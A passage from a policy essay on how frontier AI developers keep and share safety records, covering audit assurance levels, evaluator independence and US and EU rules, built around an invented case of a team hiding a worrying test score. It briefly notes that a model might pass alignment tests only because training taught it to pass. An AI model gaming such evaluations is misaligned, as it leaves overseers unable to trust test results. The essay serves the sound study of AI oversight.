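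The samples worked so well because the habit was so common. If 90% of staff use unapproved apps, a random sample of five will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only three of an AI developer's 300 employees had discussed the 62% score on a private app, a random sample of ten would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. Searching personal phones is also intrusive, and staff may refuse unless their contracts or the law require them to cooperate.

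### Decisions that leave no record

The financial firms' messages still existed on somebody's phone, but if an app had deleted them after a day, an auditor might have found only that the app was there and that someone had switched deletion on. Safety evidence can also disappear without anyone meaning to hide it. The NTSB found that cockpit voice recorders holding only two hours of sound keep losing valuable information, because new sound overwrites the old. It wants aircraft to have 25-hour recorders. A developer can ban disappearing messages for work and set its approved tools to keep everything for a fixed period, but the ban is hard to enforce on private phones.

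Spoken decisions leave even less evidence. A developer could require whoever makes one to log it within a day if it changes a test, a safety limit, a safeguard or a release. Gating supports this rule for decisions that are carried out by computer. An executive can approve a release aloud, but the system won't load the model until they log the approval.

Decisions to do nothing are harder to capture. If the evaluation team had agreed over lunch to drop a third test, or managers had agreed to leave the 62% out of the board's slides, no system would have required them to record it. A registered plan would reveal the dropped test, and a rule that board papers must list every result would make the omission a clear breach. Where no such rule applies, the auditor depends on someone who was present when the decision was made.

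Recording every conversation would catch more, but it would make people less candid, as it may in board meetings, and they could still talk where they weren't being recorded. Staff also need to be able to speculate about a bad result before deciding anything. A reasonable duty to keep records therefore covers decisions but not discussion, although the boundary between them is blurred. For example, a manager who sees a score of 62% and asks "Are we sure about those prompts?" may be raising an honest doubt or giving an instruction. The team may then change the prompts without anyone having made a decision that the duty would cover.

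## Who may read the records

Almost every check on the invented developer requires someone outside the evaluation team to read material the company would prefer to keep private. The 200 questions and the model's answers could help someone make a weapon, but the two scores, the safety lead's objection and the executive's conditions contain no biology. A developer can therefore give different readers access to different parts of the same file.

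### What each reader needs

| Reader | Needs from the invented case | Main harm that disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Both test entries, raw outputs, messages from the week between the tests, the executive's decision record | Staff write less candidly if colleagues may read their messages |
| Board | Both scores, the objection, the two conditions, the result of the repeat test | Shareholders may be able to inspect whatever directors receive |
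| Outside auditors | The same as internal auditors, plus lodged hashes, job records and a way to test the checkpoint | Trade secrets reach rivals through auditors who work for several developers |
| Regulators | The framework in force, both scores, the risk acceptance, evidence that staff met its conditions | Hackers or freedom-of-information requests expose the files |
| Accident investigators | The full sequence of events, including who knew what and when | Staff who speak frankly lose their jobs |
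| Courts | Original documents on the disputed facts, with names and dates | An opponent uses a lawsuit to obtain trade secrets |
| The public | Both scores, the reason for the new prompts, the accepted risk and its conditions | Dangerous details spread, and strangers harass named employees |

Few of these readers need to see the biological questions. An outside auditor with the right training would have to see them to judge whether the first prompts gave away answers, but a regulator could rely on that auditor's finding. The auditor doesn't need to take away a copy of the checkpoint, since the test can run on the developer's machines. A stolen copy would be the worst leak, because the thief could use the model without its filter.

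Directors need less detail than an accident investigator, but they need it before 31 March, while they can still stop the release.

Deciding who may see names is harder, even if the records identify testers only by number. Publishing the safety lead's name could invite retaliation, yet a court may want the lead to testify. Brundage and colleagues also mention legal limits on access, including privacy law, which covers certain datasets, and export controls, which may keep some information from foreign nationals. An auditing firm may therefore have to choose which of its employees can read a file.

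### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside auditors vary most in how much they see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access given at the levels below it. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

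| Level | Duration and rough cost | Records and access | Reliance on the company's word | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of several versions of the model, with its filters on or off; an organisation chart; some private information about one system | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | Achievable |
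| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Moderate; the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models, training data, safety-related messages, authority to examine any decision | Low; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
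| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Almost none; the audit has to work against a company that is trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The researchers call their cost figures very uncertain, and both 2027 dates depend on large investments starting soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented developer could ask the model new biological questions and read the company's account of its release decision. If that account reported only the 57% figure, the auditor would probably accept it. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the decision record, which lists both tests and the safety lead's email. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to catch cherry-picked test results, but not a long-running effort to conceal them. If someone had also removed the first test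 from the decision record, the auditor would find it only if the sampled logs happened to include it.

An AAL-3 auditor reviews releases and safety exceptions as they happen, and so could question the executive on 20 March, 11 days before the model's public release. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden jobs, but the 9 March test would be very hard to find because it used so little computing.

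The scale is also meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An AAL-1 audit might correctly find that the public version of the invented model, with its filter, refuses dangerous questions, even though engineers had been using the same model without the filter since 4 March.

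Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 depends on detailed compute accounting and cryptographic evidence of training, and AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample chips for tampering. The largest demonstrations of proofs of training so far are far smaller than a frontier run. The necessary institutions do not exist yet either. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and security clearances. The researchers therefore recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

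A company may refuse to show its records to auditors at any level. If it has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and an independent mediator to handle disputes. In the invented case, the auditor would count a refusal to show the prompts against the team's explanation for changing them.

### Ways to limit access

A developer can require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises or on computers it monitors. Companies planning a merger similarly put confidential files in a "clean room" and admit a "clean team", whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide the material, so that one auditor reads the biological questions and another the emails. An auditor who leaves without copies can still record each file's hash, in case the developer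 later produces a different version in court.

Redaction lets a document travel further by removing passages from it. Readers then need to know why each passage is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. A public version of the executive's decision record might come with this list:

| Passage | Treatment | Reason | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 62% and 57% | Published | None needed | Yes |
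| Safety lead's name | Removed | Staff privacy | No |
| Examples that gave away answers | Removed | Dangerous technical detail | Yes; they are the main evidence for changing the prompts |
| How the filter recognises questions | Removed | It would help users get round the filter | Yes; the executive relied on the filter |

An independent person who has read both versions should fill in the last column. Software can also prevent a redaction from hiding an alteration. It hashes each field separately, with its own random padding, and then hashes the results together to get the entry's hash. The developer replaces a removed field with that field's hash, so a reader can still check the rest of the entry against the log.

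Summaries are easier to read than redacted documents but give the writer more freedom. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to hand over. Someone should compare each summary with its source, whoever wrote it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and a single answer matters more in a small sample.

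A developer can answer some questions without showing anyone a document, by proving a fact about a sealed record. Suppose it has committed to the first score, 124 correct answers, using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. It wants to prove that the score reached the limit of 120 without revealing the score. The difference is 4, which in seven binary digits is 0000100. The developer commits to each digit, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the hidden score minus 120. Seven binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 127, so the difference can't be negative. If the score were 114, the difference would be −6, which the digits couldn't represent.

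A regulator could use such proofs to check that every score over the limit has a matching risk acceptance. But the developer could truthfully prove that the second score was under the limit and leave out the first. To prevent this, the proof has to cover every biological-weapons test in the log, though it still can't cover a test that nobody logged.

Finally, the developer can record who opened which file, when and for what purpose. If a document leaks, the developer can use this log to narrow down who leaked it. But the log also lets the developer infer what an auditor suspects. If an auditor opens every message from 10 to 13 March, staff could guess that the auditor is interested in the decision to change the prompts, and prepare their answers. An outside custodian could hold the log and release it only after a leak.

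Outside readers are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in a security update. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that holds records from several developers would be an even more attractive target, which is a good argument for on-site reading.

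### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

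In private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

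Both measures would reduce leaks but weaken the audit. Testers might not describe a suppressed result while a colleague from management is listening. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests. A ban on working at two developers would make it harder to compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

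Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. In the invented case, the evaluation team and the safety lead disagree about the wording of the prompts, which is also one of the developer's methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and those methods are valuable to competitors.

Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, reports that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. For firms that are still getting to know its models, Anthropic reserves the right to check their reports and sign them off. OpenAI denied wanting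 sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to take out confidential details, and evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

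Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement, without the access that Anthropic announced in October. They read only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

That agreement also let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, which fits poorly with the company's statement that established evaluators decide what to publish. Anthropic used neither power, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led to only minor changes, none of them to their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Still, an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously, and readers cannot measure that effect.

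The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

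Part of the disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

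Paying for an audit can also give a company influence over its auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Brundage and colleagues' rules, an audit paid for this way could not reach AAL-3, however much the evaluators saw. More such contracts will follow, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported in early December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

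### Cockpit voice recorders

Aviation has long opened sensitive records to a few readers for one purpose. A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech, their radio calls and sounds such as alarms. After a serious accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board forms a small group to listen to the recording and write a transcript. The group usually includes people from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, who know the voices and the equipment.

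US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings. It publishes a transcript of the parts that bear on the accident, with symbols marking where it removed irrelevant or obscene words. People suing over the crash can obtain more only if a judge examines the material in private and finds that they need it for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use to that case. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

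The flight data recorder logs speed, altitude and the position of the controls. This data is not kept secret the way cockpit voice recordings are, and the NTSB regularly publishes it. AI developers could draw a similar line between technical data, such as test scores and checkpoint hashes, and private conversation, such as the safety lead's emails and the directors' discussion. The executive's risk acceptance should not be protected like private conversation, because it is a formal act for which he is supposed to answer.

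Access rules only help if the records still exist. After an Alaska Airlines flight lost its door plug, nobody cut the power to the two-hour cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the accident. A developer whose email system deletes messages after 30 days would lose the safety lead's objection of 18 March on 17 April, two days before the repeat test was due. A serious incident or a failed test should therefore suspend deletion automatically.

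Cockpit recordings are an imperfect comparison. An airliner crash is public knowledge, but someone who used the invented model to plan an attack might never reveal it, so investigators might not know to ask for the records. A public agency also decides who may listen to a cockpit recording, whereas AI developers still choose most of their own evaluators.

### Public evidence or confidential review

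Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. Under their proposal, auditors would share full reports with the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Limiting publication also helps auditors get information, because a developer would show them less if it had to publish everything they saw.

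Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science can't yet support the auditing and verification that people talk about. Companies don't make standardised, clearly testable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A model might score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

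Her argument is strongest where experts disagree about what the evidence means. An auditor can confirm in private that the invented developer's filter was running on 31 March, and the public loses little by not seeing the server logs. But no accepted standard settles whether a model that scores about 60% is safe to release behind such a filter, so a confidential verdict mostly reflects the opinion of whoever gave it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

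Confidential access let METR see that Anthropic's central estimate of its research speed-up was just below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the company's public wording. But other researchers can't examine the private figures to check whether METR read them correctly.

For the invented release, a sensible compromise would be to publish both scores, the number of questions, the fact that the prompts changed after the first result, the substance of the objection, and the executive's conditions. Any statistician could then point out that 200 questions are too few to separate 62% from 57%. Only a biologist with clearance would read the questions, and they should be free to publish a disagreement with the developer's explanation.

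## What laws, bills and company pledges require

Auditors, regulators and the public can read test scores only if the developer kept them. None of the American laws written for frontier developers requires a company to keep every dangerous-capability test result, or a record of who accepted a risk and why. These laws mostly regulate what companies publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in several American states and abroad, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring developers to keep the records behind those frameworks.

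### The rules side by side

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The White House accord is a set of promises by six companies.

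| Regime | What the developer must write or keep | For how long | Who may see it | Must alteration or omission be detectable? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, any text removed from them, summaries of internal-use risk | Removed text: 5 years | The public sees redacted documents; a state office gets the summaries | No | $1 million per violation |
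| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | Removed text: 5 years | The same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar documents, plus a yearly audit report | Audit report: life of the model plus 5 years | Auditors; the developer publishes audit results | No, but an auditor may notice gaps | Civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Descriptions of tests, results and safeguards; key decisions; reasons for going ahead | Descriptions: at least 10 years | The EU's AI Office | No, but incomplete answers to the Office can lead to a fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
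| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Framework, release reports, removed text, audit report | Removed text: at least 5 years; audit report: deployment plus 5 years | Auditors see the records; the public sees redacted reports | No, but the auditor describes deviations | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers (bill) | Verifier's reports and supporting materials | At least 5 years | Verifiers, the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General | No, but the verifier certifies that it left out nothing material | $1 million per violation per day, but not for failing to keep records |
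| White House accord | Nothing specific | Not set | An auditor the company hires | No | None |

No regime in the table requires a tamper-evident log, such as a hash chain or a lodged hash. If a developer edited a test score before an audit, the change could go undetected because usually nobody else would have a copy of the original.

### The three state laws

The text of New York's law is also a good guide to California's, because Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and release reports. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that some differences remain.

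The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that describes how they set limits for dangerous capabilities and how they review test results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

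The duty to keep records is much narrower. A developer that removes information from a published document must explain the redaction and keep the removed text for five years. Even this duty has no obvious penalty. New York's fines cover missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework, but not failure to keep redacted text.

New York's original RAISE Act had a stronger rule. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes a duty to keep testing records for as long as a model is in use plus five years. Under the original text, the records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But the governor had negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed the original article and replaced it with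 one closer to California's, without the duty to keep testing records, so the original rule never took effect.

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike the other two laws, it requires yearly audits by an independent third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report contains the auditor's conclusions, so these could be kept longer than the test logs that support them.

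All three states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. These reports put a company's account of events on record while memories are fresh. They would not have helped in the invented case, because two test scores and a disputed release did not amount to an incident.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks and document their tests. The Code of Practice gives the details, and its safety and security chapter (2025) comes closest to requiring a decision record. Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping detailed descriptions of their safeguards, their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They also commit to keeping track of the key decisions in their risk assessment.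 Records of these decisions can stay in separate files if the company can compile them when the AI Office asks.

Around the time of release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. The executive's decision record of 20 March would supply much of this information.

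The Code also asks for at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. If the first prompts in the invented test had revealed the answers to 12 of the 200 questions, a random sample of five would include at least one of those questions only about 27% of the time.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The European Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information. An omission therefore becomes punishable once the Office asks the right question, and Martino Lena's proposed list of judgement points would help the Office know what to ask. A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance with the Act another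 way.

China's rules require providers to file certain algorithms with the regulator and keep network logs for at least six months. These requirements relate more to running a service than to deciding whether to release a model.

### Yearly audits under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would sort companies into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish release reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, defined as one that over a three-year period has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on developing AI, would also need a public framework and a yearly outside audit. Developers in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts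 roughly five companies in the top tier.

Under the bill, an auditor would determine each year whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would have timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report would describe any material departure from the framework, with the developer's reasons, and assess internal controls in detail. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings.

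In return, the bill would let the developer protect its secrets by making the auditor read files on its premises and by restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions are sensible for 200 questions about biological weapons, but the developer could also apply them to the safety lead's email if it considered the email a trade secret or confidential business information. If the email later disappeared, an auditor who had not been allowed to copy it or take notes could only testify from memory. Accountants who audit listed American companies, by contrast, have to keep their own files for seven years.

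The developer would have to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer is deployed", plus five years. Read literally, this wording starts the five years only when the company has no frontier model in use, so the developer may have to keep the report longer than the drafters intended. The developer would also have to keep any redacted text for at least five years, explain each redaction publicly, and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. Under a different clause, that official would receive only a redacted audit report, so the drafters still have to decide which version the official should get.

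Like New York's law, the bill requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless the two sides agree on another schedule.

It contains no general duty to keep decision records, and the auditor's right of access covers only records that exist. If the invented executive had accepted the risk by phone and written nothing down, the auditor could criticise the developer's controls, but the company would not have broken a record-keeping rule. A duty could still arise indirectly. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and could include decision records among them. The developer must also comply with its own framework, so a company that promises to log every risk acceptance could be fined for failing to do so. The same mechanism exists in California and New York, and unfortunately it lets a company reduce its legal exposure by promising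 less.

### Licensed verifiers

Section 5 of the bill would subject the largest developers to a more demanding review than the yearly audit, which checks whether a company followed its own rules. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether those rules and the safeguards are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

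At least every six months, a verifier would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. One of its senior officials would certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information. Security restrictions on verifiers would have to be narrowly tailored, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that. A verifier that had approved the invented release because of the 57% score, and then learned of the 62% score, would have to consider whether its approval still stood.

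The bill would require both the developer and the verifier to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. This is the bill's closest equivalent to a rule on preserving evidence, but it is unlikely to cover a test that the verifier never heard about. The list of violations for which a developer can be fined omits this subsection, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. A verifier that failed to keep its files could lose its licence.

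Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Most organisations might refuse the work without some protection of this kind. But financial auditors document their work carefully partly because they can be sued, and verifiers would have less of that incentive.

### The bill's status and its effect on state laws

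The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. The bill has industry support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

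The July text would displace much of the state legislation if Congress passed it. Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Broadband Breakfast reports that under a later summary, which Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand.

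Section 9 of the July text covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports. A state rule that only required companies to keep test results, not to disclose them or hire an auditor, might therefore remain valid even under that text, though a court would have to decide.

An earlier House draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also omits this protection, which is useful because employees may be the only people who know that a record is missing.

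### Promises by companies

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan reports the deadlines they agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

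The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the listed commitments covers records, so a company could hire an auditor and decide afterward what the auditor may read. The board committee might leave a better audit trail, because companies incorporated in Delaware have good legal reasons to keep minutes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside companies, and government power to block risky training. He would also have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce this wait, a regulator would need to know when the model was ready and when staff first used it for research. The invented developer recorded no decision about internal use on 4 March, so it would have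 trouble proving that it had waited.

In their safety frameworks, some companies promise to keep some records. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compile a report on a model's capabilities and collect comments on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both before a release. Google DeepMind's framework contains no comparable commitment about its councils' records.

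Under Anthropic's rule, the directors in the invented case would have received the safety lead's objection in writing before the release. But none of the three frameworks specifies how long the company keeps these documents, and each company can rewrite its framework. California requires the company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, so a release may be over before the change is published.

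### The first test result under each regime

Suppose every regime had applied to the invented release, and the evaluation team had wanted to forget about the test of 9 March.

| Regime | Would the 62% score have survived? |
|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | Only if the developer had put it in a published document and then redacted it |
| New York's original text | Probably, with enough detail to repeat the test |
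| Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit | Only in the audit report, if the auditor found the score and mentioned it |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Yes, if it was among the materials supporting a verifier's report |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, in the description of evaluations and their results |
| White House accord | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks | Probably, if it was in the report to the safety group or the board |

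A developer that blacks out the 62% in its release report must keep the figure for five years, but the redaction rule doesn't require this if the report never included the figure.

Leaving the score out could break a different rule. California and New York forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would bar developers from knowingly conveying a false impression in a release report. The bill would also require the report to cover "each assessment" of catastrophic risk under the framework, and its results. A report with only the 57% might violate all three. But each has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the team sincerely believed, or could claim to have believed, that the first prompts were faulty. To show otherwise, a prosecutor would want the original record, which none of these laws requires the developer to keep.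 American law punishes people who destroy documents to obstruct a federal investigation, but that helps little if the team never logged the test.

Much therefore depends on whether the first run counts as an assessment. The team could call it a trial of the prompts, or treat the two runs as one assessment with a single final result. The 6 March plan, which called for a single run, is the best evidence against both descriptions, but no regime in the table requires a developer to write such a plan.

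The developer would also have to keep the surviving documents for different lengths of time. If it withdrew the model on 31 March 2028, the state laws would let it delete the text it had redacted from its release report in 2031. It would have to keep the audit report until at least 2033 in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, and the EU descriptions until 2036. The longer periods are easier to defend, because a biological attack might come years after someone used a model to help plan it.

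### Audits without records made at the time

Financial auditing rests on a separate duty to keep accounts. Since 1977, US law has required listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, whether or not an auditor is due. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act adopt the audit but not the duty to keep records. Critics can fairly object that such an audit begins too late. By the time an auditor arrived in December 2026, the invented tests would be nine months old. The testers might honestly misremember why they had changed the prompts, and anything they then wrote for the auditor would record what they believed in December rather than their reasons at the time.

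Rosenbacke and colleagues want objections to a decision answered while there is still time to stop, but a yearly audit can't make anyone do that.

Audits could plausibly lead companies to keep records of routine decisions, especially from the second audit onwards, because a company that can't show how it reviewed its test results will struggle to get a favourable report. They are less likely to have this effect when a test score is embarrassing, because a missing document may harm the company less than the document would. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would work continuously, so they could see decisions as they happen, but they would cover only the largest developers.

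Legislators might also prefer to leave record-keeping to regulators, because a statute that prescribed particular formats would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep Ojewale and colleagues' event schema out of law, but it hardly applies to a plain duty to keep test results, which New York expressed without prescribing any software.

### Cost and box-ticking

The direct cost of an audit looks small beside the budgets of the companies concerned, which partly answers the worry that a duty to keep records would cost a lot and produce little except paperwork. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. A company at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for yearly audits spends $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3%. Keeping test results costs even less, because the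 files are small.

Staff time and delay are harder to estimate, and nobody has published good figures for a frontier developer. The burden could be serious if researchers had to justify every change of wording in every experiment. It would also be heaviest for smaller companies, which is a reason to exempt them from audits, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Some of the concern about cost comes from having to follow different rules in different states. That concern is weaker now because the three state laws are similar enough for Davis Wright Tremaine to call them a de facto national compliance standard. But opposition has continued. A Utah bill with the same computing threshold passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast.

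The more serious objection is that audits and decision records can become box-ticking. A company audited against its own framework benefits from keeping it vague, since almost any conduct complies with a promise to "review results carefully". A junior employee might fill in a decision record's objections field after the meeting. Boeing had long, detailed rules for removal records, but nobody created the record that mattered.

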